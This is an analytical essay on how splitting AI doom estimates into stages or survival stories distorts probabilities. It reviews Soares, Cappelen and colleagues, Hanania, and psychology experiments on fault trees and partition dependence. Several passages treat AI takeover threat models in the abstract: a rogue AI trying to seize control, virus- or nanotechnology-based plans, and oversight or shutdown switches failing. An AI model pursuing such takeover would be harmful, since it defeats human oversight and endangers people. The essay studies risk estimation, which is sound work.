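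### The pull toward the middle, reversed

This error can be large for the forecaster who never gives anything less than 5%. If the true risk is 10%, this forecaster says 14% when asked about the whole risk. When asked about ten mutually exclusive routes of 1% each, they say 5.9% for each, which adds up to 59%. If the same risk is divided into nineteen routes, the sum passes 100%, and the forecaster will notice that something is wrong.

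When the forecaster divides survival into requirements, the result doesn't reveal the error, because a product of probabilities never exceeds 1. The table shows the risk they report when they judge each requirement assuming humanity has met the earlier ones.

| True risk | Judged whole | 3 requirements | 6 requirements | 24 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 22% | 33% | 74% |
| 80% | 77% | 81% | 84% | 94% |

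The same person would report the 10% risk as 3% after dividing the catastrophe into 24 equal steps. So two people with the same beliefs and habits could report 3% and 74% because one divided the catastrophe into steps and the other divided survival into requirements. Dividing survival helps when the direct estimate of the risk is too low. For the 80% risk, dividing survival into three requirements gives a better estimate than not dividing it.

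### A hundred years and twelve laboratories

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in reply to a blogger who had multiplied the probabilities of five stages. To survive the next hundred years, humanity must survive each of them. A forecaster who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might feel that 99% is a reasonable chance of surviving it, and feel the same about every other year. But 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.37, which implies a 63% chance of doom. Harms is very pessimistic about AI, but he offers this as an example of bad reasoning. He thinks a forecaster can't use a general impression to estimate the chance of surviving a single year far into a specific scenario.

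Using 99% for every year assumes that the years are independent, so surviving ninety years would be no evidence about the ninety-first. The years are not independent if their risks share a cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that nobody can control advanced AI, in which case each year brings a 10% risk, and a 90% chance that it poses no risk. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in Harms's example, but the risk over the century is only 10%. Anyone still alive in 2093 would have strong evidence that AI was safe, and should put that year's risk at about 1 in 100,000.

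Cappelen and colleagues use a similar argument in earnest. They doubt that people could keep detecting and disabling dangerous AI systems for thousands of years, because most safety techniques depend on something fallible, such as a human overseer or a shutdown switch, and small risks accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. To keep the total risk under 5% over 3,000 years, a constant yearly risk would have to stay below about 1 in 58,000. But the yearly risk could fall. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. To the hope that AI will help make AI safer, they reply that safety will sometimes lag behind new capabilities, so a long enough future will contain many dangerous periods. That may be right, but it depends on whether such periods become rarer, which we can't infer from the number of years.

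The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator* (2026) treats each laboratory, rather than each year, as a separate route to doom. It accompanies a book that favours building superintelligence over pausing, and its default settings came from the AI model Grok 4.2. In the pause scenario, twelve laboratories work in secret, each with a 38% chance of causing doom, and one failure is enough. The calculator gives a 99.7% chance of doom, which is correct if the laboratories are independent (1 − 0.62¹²).

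Secrecy would stop the laboratories from sharing breakthroughs, but it wouldn't make their failures independent. They would probably train their systems in similar ways, so a problem that was easy for one would tend to be easy for the others. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each laboratory has a 74% chance of failing if it is hard and a 2% chance if it is easy. Each laboratory still has a 38% chance of failing overall, but the chance that at least one fails drops to 61%. If all twelve succeed or fail together, it drops to 38%.

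In the calculator's open scenario, with 24 open laboratories and six secret ones, the chance of doom from AI is only 9.7%. The risk per laboratory is lower there, at 8%, but thirty independent laboratories at 8% would still give a 92% chance of doom. Under the calculator's rules, an open laboratory that solves the problem tells everybody, so further open laboratories add no risk. This rule accounts for most of the remaining difference. With nuclear war and some other dangers included, the calculator's result is that building beats pausing by 82 percentage points. That result depends heavily on treating secret laboratories as separate routes to doom and open ones as helpers.

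### Soares's case for many routes

Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance that artificial general intelligence ruins the world within our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that survival is the outcome that requires many things to happen in a particular way, in reply to people who thought he saw catastrophe like that. For survival, the state of the world must allow someone to use AI to make things go well, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and the organisations involved must behave sensibly. Under these headings he lists sixteen more specific conditions, and he says the list is incomplete. For example, researchers must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the leading team must not leak its technology.

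Soares gives no probabilities for the individual conditions. If they were independent, an average chance of 87% each would be enough to bring survival down to 10%. He anticipates the objection that his estimate is low because the list is long, and agrees that the conditions are correlated, since a civilisation able to meet one would probably be able to meet the others. He says that however many problems he lists, his probability of survival can't fall below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He has a low opinion of that competence, and his main example is the American government's response to COVID, which included a ban on private testing.

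Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent and meets each of the sixteen conditions with probability 97%, and a 90% chance that it is incompetent and meets each with probability 60%. Any one condition then has about a 64% chance of being met, and multiplying sixteen of those chances together gives a 0.07% chance of survival. The correct figure is 6.2%, nearly all of it from futures in which humanity is competent. Soares's lower limit is not quite as firm as he suggests, because even a competent civilisation can fail to meet a condition. With 32 conditions, the chance of survival falls to 3.8%.

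The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who puts the risk at around 10%, is unconvinced by Soares's argument. He writes that when a division like Carlsmith's gives a low number, either the method is biased or catastrophe really does require several things to happen, and that people should give some weight to both explanations. He felt pressure from those around him to accept that Soares had settled the matter. He also complains that Soares states what must go right without arguing that it is unlikely to, so readers have to rely on their intuitions. He expects that the defence department would handle a dangerous AI, and he thinks it is much more competent than the agencies that handled COVID. One of Soares's defenders conceded that it was too strong to say Soares had "debunked" the idea that catastrophe requires several things to happen. The defender still found Soares's case for many routes persuasive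 and considered step-by-step estimates unreliable in general, but agreed that nobody should assume either structure without arguments about the world.

Another reader noticed that the list leaves out one way of surviving: a rogue AI might try to take over and lose. If it had a 30% chance of losing after everything else had gone wrong, a 94% risk would fall to 66%. Soares's side answered that human reasoning is so poor that a more capable system would almost certainly win. A commenter on Sempere's essay added that different takeover plans may share obstacles. A plan that relies on an engineered virus and one that relies on nanotechnology both require materials and a sophisticated laboratory, so having more plans helps the AI less than it seems to.

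### Four stories in which humanity survives

Each requirement for survival that Soares adds to his list raises the estimated risk, while each route to survival that Cappelen and colleagues add to theirs lowers it. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes Cappelen and colleagues' method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what might save us.

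One of the philosophers' imaginary forecasters, the "alignment fan", gives scientific barriers a 10% chance of saving humanity, a ban on research 20%, AI systems with harmless goals 50%, and human oversight 40%, each assuming that the earlier stories have failed. As each story is taken into account, the risk falls from 100% to 90%, 72%, 36% and 21.6%. A forecaster with more faith in a ban gives the four stories 5%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and ends at 47.9%. A "hesitant pessimist" gives each story between 5% and 25%, from which the philosophers calculate a risk between roughly 24% and 81%. The upper figure is right, but the lower one should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

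They conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. They point out that even someone who gives an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful must give harmless goals and oversight together a 75% chance of success to keep the risk down to 5%. They consider this a strong commitment, though an optimist might reply that 75% is not an extreme probability.

Grossi argues that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should put the risk higher than it first appears, because of how the stories relate to one another. In any case, having no reason to favour an outcome doesn't determine a single estimate. The risk is 6.25% if each story has an even chance, 25% if each of the two premises behind the stories has an even chance, and 20% if the five possible endings (four kinds of survival, and destruction) are equally likely.

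The stories can also fail for the same reason. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that strategic conflict between humans and AI systems would make it harder both to give the systems harmless goals and to oversee them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven safety techniques with seven general ways they might fail, and tentatively concludes that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. One is that developers may refuse to accept a less capable system for the sake of safety. A shared cause of failure raises the total risk here because doom requires every safeguard to fail, whereas it lowered the risk in the case of laboratories, any one of which could cause doom. If the alignment fan decided that oversight had only a 20% chance of working once attempts to give the systems harmless goals had failed, the risk would rise from 21.6% to 28.8%.

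The pull toward the middle also affects this list. Our forecaster gives every survival story at least a 5% chance, even one that could not work, so listing fourteen impossible stories would cut their estimate of the risk in half.

### Hanania's eight reasons

Richard Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, uses the same arithmetic to argue against the people he calls doomers. He says they are wrong if even one of the sceptics' arguments is right. Ten arguments, each with a 20% chance of being right, would give the sceptics an 89% chance of being right overall. He then lists eight reasons for scepticism, with probabilities he admits he made up.

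| Reason why doom fails | Probability | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Greater intelligence brings diminishing returns | 25% | 75% |
| Alignment is easy | 30% | 52.5% |
| AI seeks power only if someone programs it to | 25% | 39.4% |
| AI will be benevolent | 10% | 35.4% |
| AI will find it useful to negotiate with us | 10% | 31.9% |
| AI systems will keep one another in check | 10% | 28.7% |
| AI research will stagnate | 35% | 18.7% |
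| We misunderstand what intelligence is | 35% | 12.1% |

Hanania's 12% is correct if the reasons are independent. He later reaches 4% by multiplying the 12% by a 60% chance that a solution exists and a 60% chance that politics allows it. The 4% is therefore the probability of a catastrophe that people could have prevented, not his estimate of doom.

The total risk depends heavily on whether the reasons are independent. If the two 35% reasons always held together, and the smaller reasons held only when they did, the risk would be 65%. If the reasons overlapped as little as possible, at least one would hold in every possible future, and the risk would be zero. Hanania's eight probabilities are consistent with either result. He concedes that one can divide the arguments at will and that his third reason may be part of the second, in which case dropping it would raise the risk to 16%. But he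 thinks there are more ways to split arguments than to merge them, so a more detailed list would make the doomers' case look weaker. Adding detail should not change the total. If he divided easy alignment into ten methods, their combined chance of success would still have to be 30%, unless he had found a reason to change his estimate.

Some of the reasons also might not be enough to ensure survival, even if true. Hanania himself says that AI systems keeping one another in check could create dangers as well as opportunities, and strongly diminishing returns to intelligence might still leave AI with enough of an advantage to cause a catastrophe. If each reason, when true, prevented catastrophe only half the time, the risk would be 38%.

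Several of his readers objected that one could equally prove doom by listing ways AI might kill us. One reader defended the asymmetry, arguing that ways of dying exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, while reasons for survival can all be true together and will push the risk toward zero as they accumulate. But later reasons reduce the risk only in futures where the earlier ones have failed, and they may be unlikely to hold there. If the first reason has a 50% chance of holding, and the chances for later ones, given that all earlier ones failed, are 5%, 0.5% and so on, the risk never falls below 47%.

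Hanania draws the opposite conclusion from Cappelen and colleagues, though their numbers are similar. He presents his 12% as grounds for scepticism, while they present a lower figure, the 6.25% they get by giving each story an even chance, as grounds for concern. He puts the burden of proof on whoever tells the elaborate story of doom, and they put it on whoever expects to survive. Where the burden falls doesn't change the probability, and Hanania agrees that even 4% is high enough for people to work on the problem.

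### What the list leaves out

The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks Cappelen and colleagues may have overstated the risk by missing a survival story in which many AI systems have superhuman capabilities but none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues had mentioned such a stalemate and classified it as oversight. They also counted divine intervention as a special kind of oversight and the merging of humans with AI as a special kind of alignment. But they define oversight as humans detecting and disabling dangerous systems, and in Dung's example humans may do neither.

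Adding a single entry covering every other way of surviving would make the list logically complete. Dung replies that nobody can estimate the probability of an entry whose contents they haven't thought of, and that a broad entry doesn't help if the forecaster forgot some of its cases when choosing the number. He therefore treats the result as an upper bound on the risk. Adding up the stories of destruction we have thought of gives a lower bound, because it leaves out the rest. If the destruction stories added up to 12% and the survival stories left a risk of 6.25%, at least one set of estimates would be wrong.

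In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept a stalemate between AI systems as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but they doubt that the true figure is much lower. They compare this to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. Someone can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for any other reason. The analogy is limited because we know from long experience why people miss parties and have no such experience of surviving superintelligence. Still, a missing story would have to be quite likely to change the estimate much. A fifth story with a 20% chance would lower the estimate from 6.25% to 5%, while one with a 90% chance would lower it to 0.6%.

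Dung's bounds also hold only if the individual probabilities are right. Someone who assigns too high a probability to the four survival stories can underestimate the risk even if they have missed a fifth story.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* deals with a remainder on the other side, among the routes to destruction. It considers misaligned AI, human misuse, careless organisations and competition between developers, and leaves open how to combine them because they overlap and influence one another. Its equation for the total risk is, in words:

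P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without that catastrophe)

Here "permanent loss" means extinction, irreversible collapse or a lasting loss of human control over the future, and "catastrophe" means a specified disaster on the scale of a whole civilisation. Permanent loss can also happen without the catastrophe, for example if people gradually hand over their institutions to AI and can never take them back. Suppose the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening and a 30% chance of causing permanent loss if it happens, which contributes 6%, and gradual loss of control adds 4%. The total chance of permanent loss is then 10%, and a forecaster who stops at 6% has assumed that the gradual route is impossible.

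The 30% in this example can mislead on its own. A safety measure might reduce catastrophes from 20% to 8% of futures, mostly by preventing ones from which humanity would have recovered, and reduce permanent ones from 6% to 4%. The chance that a catastrophe is permanent would then rise from 30% to 50%, even though the measure had made everyone safer.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A complete list can still rest on a mistaken theory or a slip in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the probability of catastrophe given that the argument behind it is sound. The probability we want is:

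P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe given a sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(catastrophe given a flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, then the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The true flaw rate may be higher than 1 in 1,000. They cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

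"Probing the Improbable" divides the soundness of an argument into three conditions. The theory must be adequate, the model must apply it adequately, and the calculations must be correct. The paper gives 1 in 1,000 as a plausible chance of a mistake in a simple calculation, based partly on how often hospitals get drug doses wrong. The literature on AI risk also contains such mistakes. The hesitant pessimist's 24%, for example, should have been 32%.

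The formula changes extreme estimates the most. The "strong optimist" of Cappelen and colleagues gives a 0.01% chance of destruction. If there is a 10% chance that the four-story analysis is flawed, and a 5% risk if it is, the total becomes about 0.5%, roughly fifty times higher. The same assumptions barely change an estimate of 6.25%. The formula lowers very high estimates, such as the 99.7% from the Lifeboat calculator's model of secret laboratories. If there is a 20% chance that the model is wrong, and a 10% risk if it is, the total falls to about 82%.

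The hard part is choosing the risk to assume if the argument fails, because the forecaster can no longer use the argument to estimate it. Sempere suggested that his forecasting group ask for this number, along with the probability that the model is roughly correct. The assumed risk is a direct estimate, with all the weaknesses of one. Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that the conclusion depends entirely on a flawed argument. Cappelen's four stories and Hanania's eight reasons would not count as independent, because they share several entries and the same method of multiplying.

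## Experiments on how division changes judged probabilities

Engineers often estimate how likely a system is to fail by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing. Their tree listed reasons why a car might fail to start. They asked people to suppose that such failures had delayed 100 trips, and to say how many of the delays each branch had caused. One group of students saw six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed.

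Anyone who took the omissions into account would have moved the missing causes to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average shares for that branch:

| Group | Full tree | Pruned tree | Pruned tree, if nothing were lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first pruned tree | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, second pruned tree | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
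| Mechanics, first pruned tree | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved 16% of the missing share on the first pruned tree and 28% on the second. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved 41%. The psychologists describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, though only 29 mechanics took part. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

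People gave a branch a larger total share when it was presented as two branches, while adding detail to the whole tree changed little. The psychologists compared their groups with one another and not with repair records, so the results don't show which tree led to more accurate estimates. The results do support Dung's distrust of catch-all entries. A forecaster who lists three routes to an AI catastrophe and adds a fourth entry for everything else will probably give the fourth too little probability.

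Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may not think of causes the tree doesn't show, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes.

### Support theory

Failing to think of unlisted cases is also central to support theory. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, depends on the support s for each:

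P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

The theory's main rule is that unpacking a description can raise its support but never lower it. A list may remind people of cases they had forgotten, or make those they had already considered seem more important.

Suppose a forecaster's support for an AI catastrophe is 2 and their support for no catastrophe is 8, which gives a judged probability of catastrophe of 20%. If naming several kinds of catastrophe doubles the support for catastrophe to 4, the probability rises to 33%. If thinking through several ways things could go well instead raises the support for no catastrophe from 8 to 12, the probability falls to 14%.

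Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the rule on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford (*Probability Judgment in Medicine*, 1995). They described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. On average, the first group gave 31% to gastroenteritis and 50% to "none of the above". The second group gave 16% to gastroenteritis and a total of 69% to the four entries that covered the first group's "none of the above". Appendicitis is an obvious possible cause of pain in that place, so the doctors with the short list already knew enough to consider it.

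In another experiment, 52 specialists in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged only one of four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital, dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of the man's four possible outcomes had to happen, so the average judged probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to more, and each was higher than the frequency in the medical literature, so the separate judgments were wrong as well as inconsistent. But when 149 medical students judged either the chance that he would survive his hospital stay or the chance that he would die there, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%.

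Redelmeier and colleagues argue against the explanation that the specialists took the question as a hint that the outcome was likely. They say such a hint should also have pushed the students' total above 100%, and that the specialists knew other doctors were judging other outcomes. A pull toward 50% doesn't explain the numbers well either. The forecaster from the earlier sections, who reports 0.9 × true value + 0.05, would give totals of 100% for two outcomes and 110% for four. If the pull were strong enough to produce 164%, no one would put any outcome below 32%, yet the specialists gave dying in hospital 14%.

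Listing more possibilities can change decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the same facts about a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a scan of her head. When it mentioned sinusitis and four more serious conditions, 32% did.

### Lists that lower the total

Other psychologists found that naming cases can lower a judged probability, a result that support theory rules out. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, questioned 162 students in Britain and the United States. One item described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. One group judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets, a second group judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of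 pets", and a third group saw "horses" in place of "tarantulas". The words "or some other" make all three versions describe the same event.

Across all the items, the students' average estimate was 56.2% when the question named no case, 57.3% when it named a typical one like the tarantulas, and 44.6% when it named an untypical one like the horses. Other students memorised a list of words that included the untypical case, then answered the question that named no case. Their average was 55.0%, so having the untypical case in mind made little difference unless the question named it.

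Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people understand a category through its typical members. In their view, naming those members changes nothing because people already had them in mind, but naming an unlikely, untypical member makes people think of it instead of a more typical one. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) also found that naming typical cases left the estimate unchanged, while naming untypical ones lowered it. For example, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease".

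An atypical case can also raise the estimate if it is more plausible than the cases it replaces. The variety of the cases matters too. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai report four experiments with a total of 1,115 people. They asked, for instance, how likely an Italian businessman was to travel next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city". Replacing Budapest and Prague with Marseilles and Helsinki tended to raise the estimates, although people in pilot studies had rated the two sets of cities as about equally typical and equally likely.

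People may be averaging the support for the listed cases when they should be adding it. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone, which averaging would produce. These people had not misread "or" as "one but not both". Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found pairs of opposite claims whose judged probabilities add up to less than 100%. For example, when some people judge how likely it is that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others judge the reverse, both groups tend to give low numbers because most people know of no evidence for either claim.

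These results show that the length of a list doesn't determine its effect. They are consistent with the results from the doctors, whose longer list contained diagnoses that fitted the patient well. A report on AI risk might well raise its readers' estimates if it refers to "an engineered pandemic or some other catastrophe", and might lower them if it refers to "a swarm of microscopic robots or some other catastrophe", even though both phrases cover every possible catastrophe.

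### Judging a combination as a whole

So far the error has been in the divided judgments, or at least might have been. People also make mistakes when they judge a combination of events without dividing it. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, let people choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events. The best-known version, which Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, retell, uses bags of marbles:

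| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, returning the marble each time | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, returning the marble each time | 52% |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on a single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven tries. Both times they chose the bet they were less likely to win. Tversky and Kahneman think people start from the chance of red on one draw, which is 90% in the first bet and 10% in the last, and don't adjust it enough.

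By the same reasoning, a forecaster who looks at seven likely steps and judges the whole story directly will tend to give too high a number, and one who looks at seven unlikely routes will tend to give too low a number. If dividing the claim and doing the arithmetic then changes the estimate, the change corrects that error. Yudkowsky doesn't consider this possibility in his warning about multiplying stages.

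The bets show the direction of the error but not its size, since all three chances lie within four percentage points of one another. Multiplying the probabilities was also unusually reliable here, because everyone knew what was in the bags and each draw was independent of the others. Someone who divides the case for an AI takeover has to guess conditional probabilities, and those guesses can easily introduce a larger error than the multiplication removes.

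### The drift toward equal shares

Lagnado and Sloman, in *Inside and outside probability judgment*, imagine a man at the races who knows only that eight horses are running. He reasonably gives each horse one chance in eight of winning. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people who know more also start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little, so their answers depend on which categories the questioner offers. This effect is called partition dependence.

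In five studies, Fox and Clemen found that people's probability judgments depended on how the possibilities were divided, both for separate events and for ranges of a number. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it also appeared among leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from others.

A question can suggest categories without listing any. In an example from *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a person who wonders whether Sunday will be hotter than the rest of the week may start from 50%, because there are two possibilities, hotter or not, while a person who wonders which day will be the hottest may start from one in seven. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same dependence on categories when people give a lower and an upper probability instead of a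 single number.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a paper on how to reduce the bias, models each answer as a mixture of the person's real belief and an equal share. With n categories, and a weight w on the equal share, a simple version is:

stated value = (1 − w) × belief + w × 1/n

Suppose that w is 0.2 and a forecaster believes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%.

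| Categories offered | Stated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One kind of catastrophe, five kinds of safe outcome | 11% |
| Catastrophe, no catastrophe | 18% |
| Five kinds of catastrophe, no catastrophe | 25% |

With two categories and a weight of 0.1, this formula is the same as the earlier sections' formula for the pull toward the middle. With n categories, estimates move toward 1/n instead of 50%, which matters a great deal for long lists. The forecaster who judged ten routes of 1% each, one at a time, reported a total of 59%. If the same person divides 100% among eleven categories (the ten routes plus "no catastrophe"), each route gets 1.8% and the routes total 18%. So it is much safer to judge routes side by side, with numbers that must add up to 100%, than to collect separate answers and add them.

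The model also provides a way to correct for the bias. If the forecaster in the table answers both the second and the third version, dividing the difference between the answers (6.7 points) by the change in the equal share (33.3 points) gives the weight, 0.2. One can then remove the equal share and recover the belief of 10%. This works only if the weight stays the same across questions. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) found in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* that the weight can change with the order of the questions and with whether they appear on the same page. They concluded that careful questionnaire design doesn't eliminate the bias, and they offer statistical corrections for what remains.

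Fox and Clemen say that the older explanations of the fault-tree result, such as forgetting unlisted causes, can't fully explain partition dependence. Partition dependence can't fully explain the fault-tree result either. When the tree shrank from seven branches to four, the equal share of the three remaining named branches rose from 43% to 75%, or by 32 points. The share that students gave those branches on the first pruned tree rose from 53% to 86%, also by about 32 points. Drift toward equal shares could explain this alone only if equal shares had a weight of 1, meaning that the students ignored what they knew about cars. They clearly didn't, since they gave the battery 43% and other engine problems 12%, so they must also have forgotten some of the missing causes.

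Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer and colleagues reported in 2013 that prices in prediction markets depend on how the organisers divide the outcomes, even though traders have money at stake. They ran a two-hour laboratory market and a market on basketball and World Cup football results that lasted several weeks. In both, a set of outcomes cost more when it was split into separate contracts than when a single contract covered it. Existing data from markets on horse races and economic statistics showed the same pattern. The researchers concede that each of the four results might have another explanation, but they know of no single alternative that would explain all four.

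### Two questions about the same machines

The wording of a question has changed forecasts about AI by decades. In January 2024 the research group AI Impacts published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, meaning machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

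Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The definitions therefore imply that full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The gap was larger in the previous round, in 2022, when they put high-level machine intelligence at 2060 and full automation at 2164. For both questions, they were told to consider what would be feasible and not what people would adopt, so slow adoption shouldn't explain the difference.

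The questions that came before the second one may explain part of the gap. Researchers who answered it had first considered several particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Full automation requires machines to do every job, so these researchers had just reviewed some of the hardest steps. The others answered about "every task" without first seeing a list. But the survey didn't vary the list and the definition separately, and some of the gap may come from the phrase "full automation of labor" itself, which sounds like a changed society however it is defined.

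The same survey's questions about extinction produced a smaller inconsistency. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that the cause would be human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so the second number shouldn't be higher than the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, and people tend to give round numbers, so the gap may be only one step between common answers. Still, the gap is in the direction support theory predicts when a question names a plausible cause.

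### Does dividing make estimates more accurate?

Dividing an estimate into parts can change it without making it more accurate. Whether division improves accuracy depends partly on how well people judge the parts, and the evidence on this is mixed.

In one study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes, after learning that car accidents kill about 50,000. They overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. For example, they guessed 183 for botulism, which killed about 2, and 24,000 for heart disease, which killed 738,000. This looks like the pull toward the middle, but people may also have kept their guesses close to the 50,000 they had been given.

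When people judged their own chances of being right, they erred in the opposite direction. In a follow-up study, 66 people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they had chosen correctly. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, and answers given odds of a million to 1 were right 90% of the time. A forecaster who is overconfident in this way would overestimate the probability of a chain of steps. For example, multiplying six steps at 99% each gives 94%, but if the correct probability for each step is 73%, the result should be 15%.

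In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested whether people estimate unknown quantities, rather than probabilities, more accurately by estimating components and multiplying them than by estimating directly. In their experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Dividing the problem improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often reduced accuracy for other quantities.

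The way errors combine makes this plausible. If a person misjudges each of four components by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about nine. That is much better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of two. If all four errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 81. Very small probabilities resemble the extreme quantities, which fits the earlier calculation, where a few steps improved the estimate for a 0.1% claim and worsened the one for a 90% claim.

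There is less research on dividing forecasts into parts than the method's popularity suggests. The forecasting blogger niplav (2024) quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised that so few studies had compared divided forecasts with direct ones. Division helped in some of the studies they found. People were better at extending a series of past figures when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately, and they also did better when they estimated the effects of several special events one by one. But Lawrence and colleagues wrote that many proposals for dividing forecasts rested on "an act of faith", or on the fact that a divided forecast is easier to defend. They added that division can reduce accuracy if it tires people out, or if the parts are less familiar or harder to think about than the whole.

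Conditional probabilities of events that nobody has seen are surely harder to think about than next month's sales. niplav points out that separating a trend from a seasonal pattern is also quite unlike multiplying the probabilities of steps, so we can learn little about estimates of AI risk from the favourable results. niplav calculated that four forecasters could run a proper test on about 70 questions in under six hours.

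niplav then tried the idea on a language model, GPT-4, which far more capable models have since replaced. The test used 100 Metaculus questions that had been settled after the model's training ended. With one prompt, GPT-4 gave only a probability. With the other, it listed the conditions that were necessary and sufficient for a yes, estimated each on the supposition that the earlier ones held, and multiplied.

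niplav scored the forecasts by the average logarithm of the probability that the model had given to what actually happened, so that a perfect forecaster would get 0. Direct forecasts scored −0.439 and divided ones −0.206. In natural logarithms, this is like giving the actual outcome 64% each time in the first case and 81% in the second. niplav had put a 75% chance on the opposite result.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of division, because only the second prompt let the model write anything before it answered. niplav still thinks that multiplying steps pushes estimates too close to zero, but suspects that the benefit of thinking about the question outweighed this. As a follow-up, niplav proposed letting the model reason step by step without telling it how, and gave a 55% chance that this would beat division. The mix of questions could also matter, because if the answer to most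 of the hundred questions was no, a method that lowers every estimate would score well even if it added no insight.

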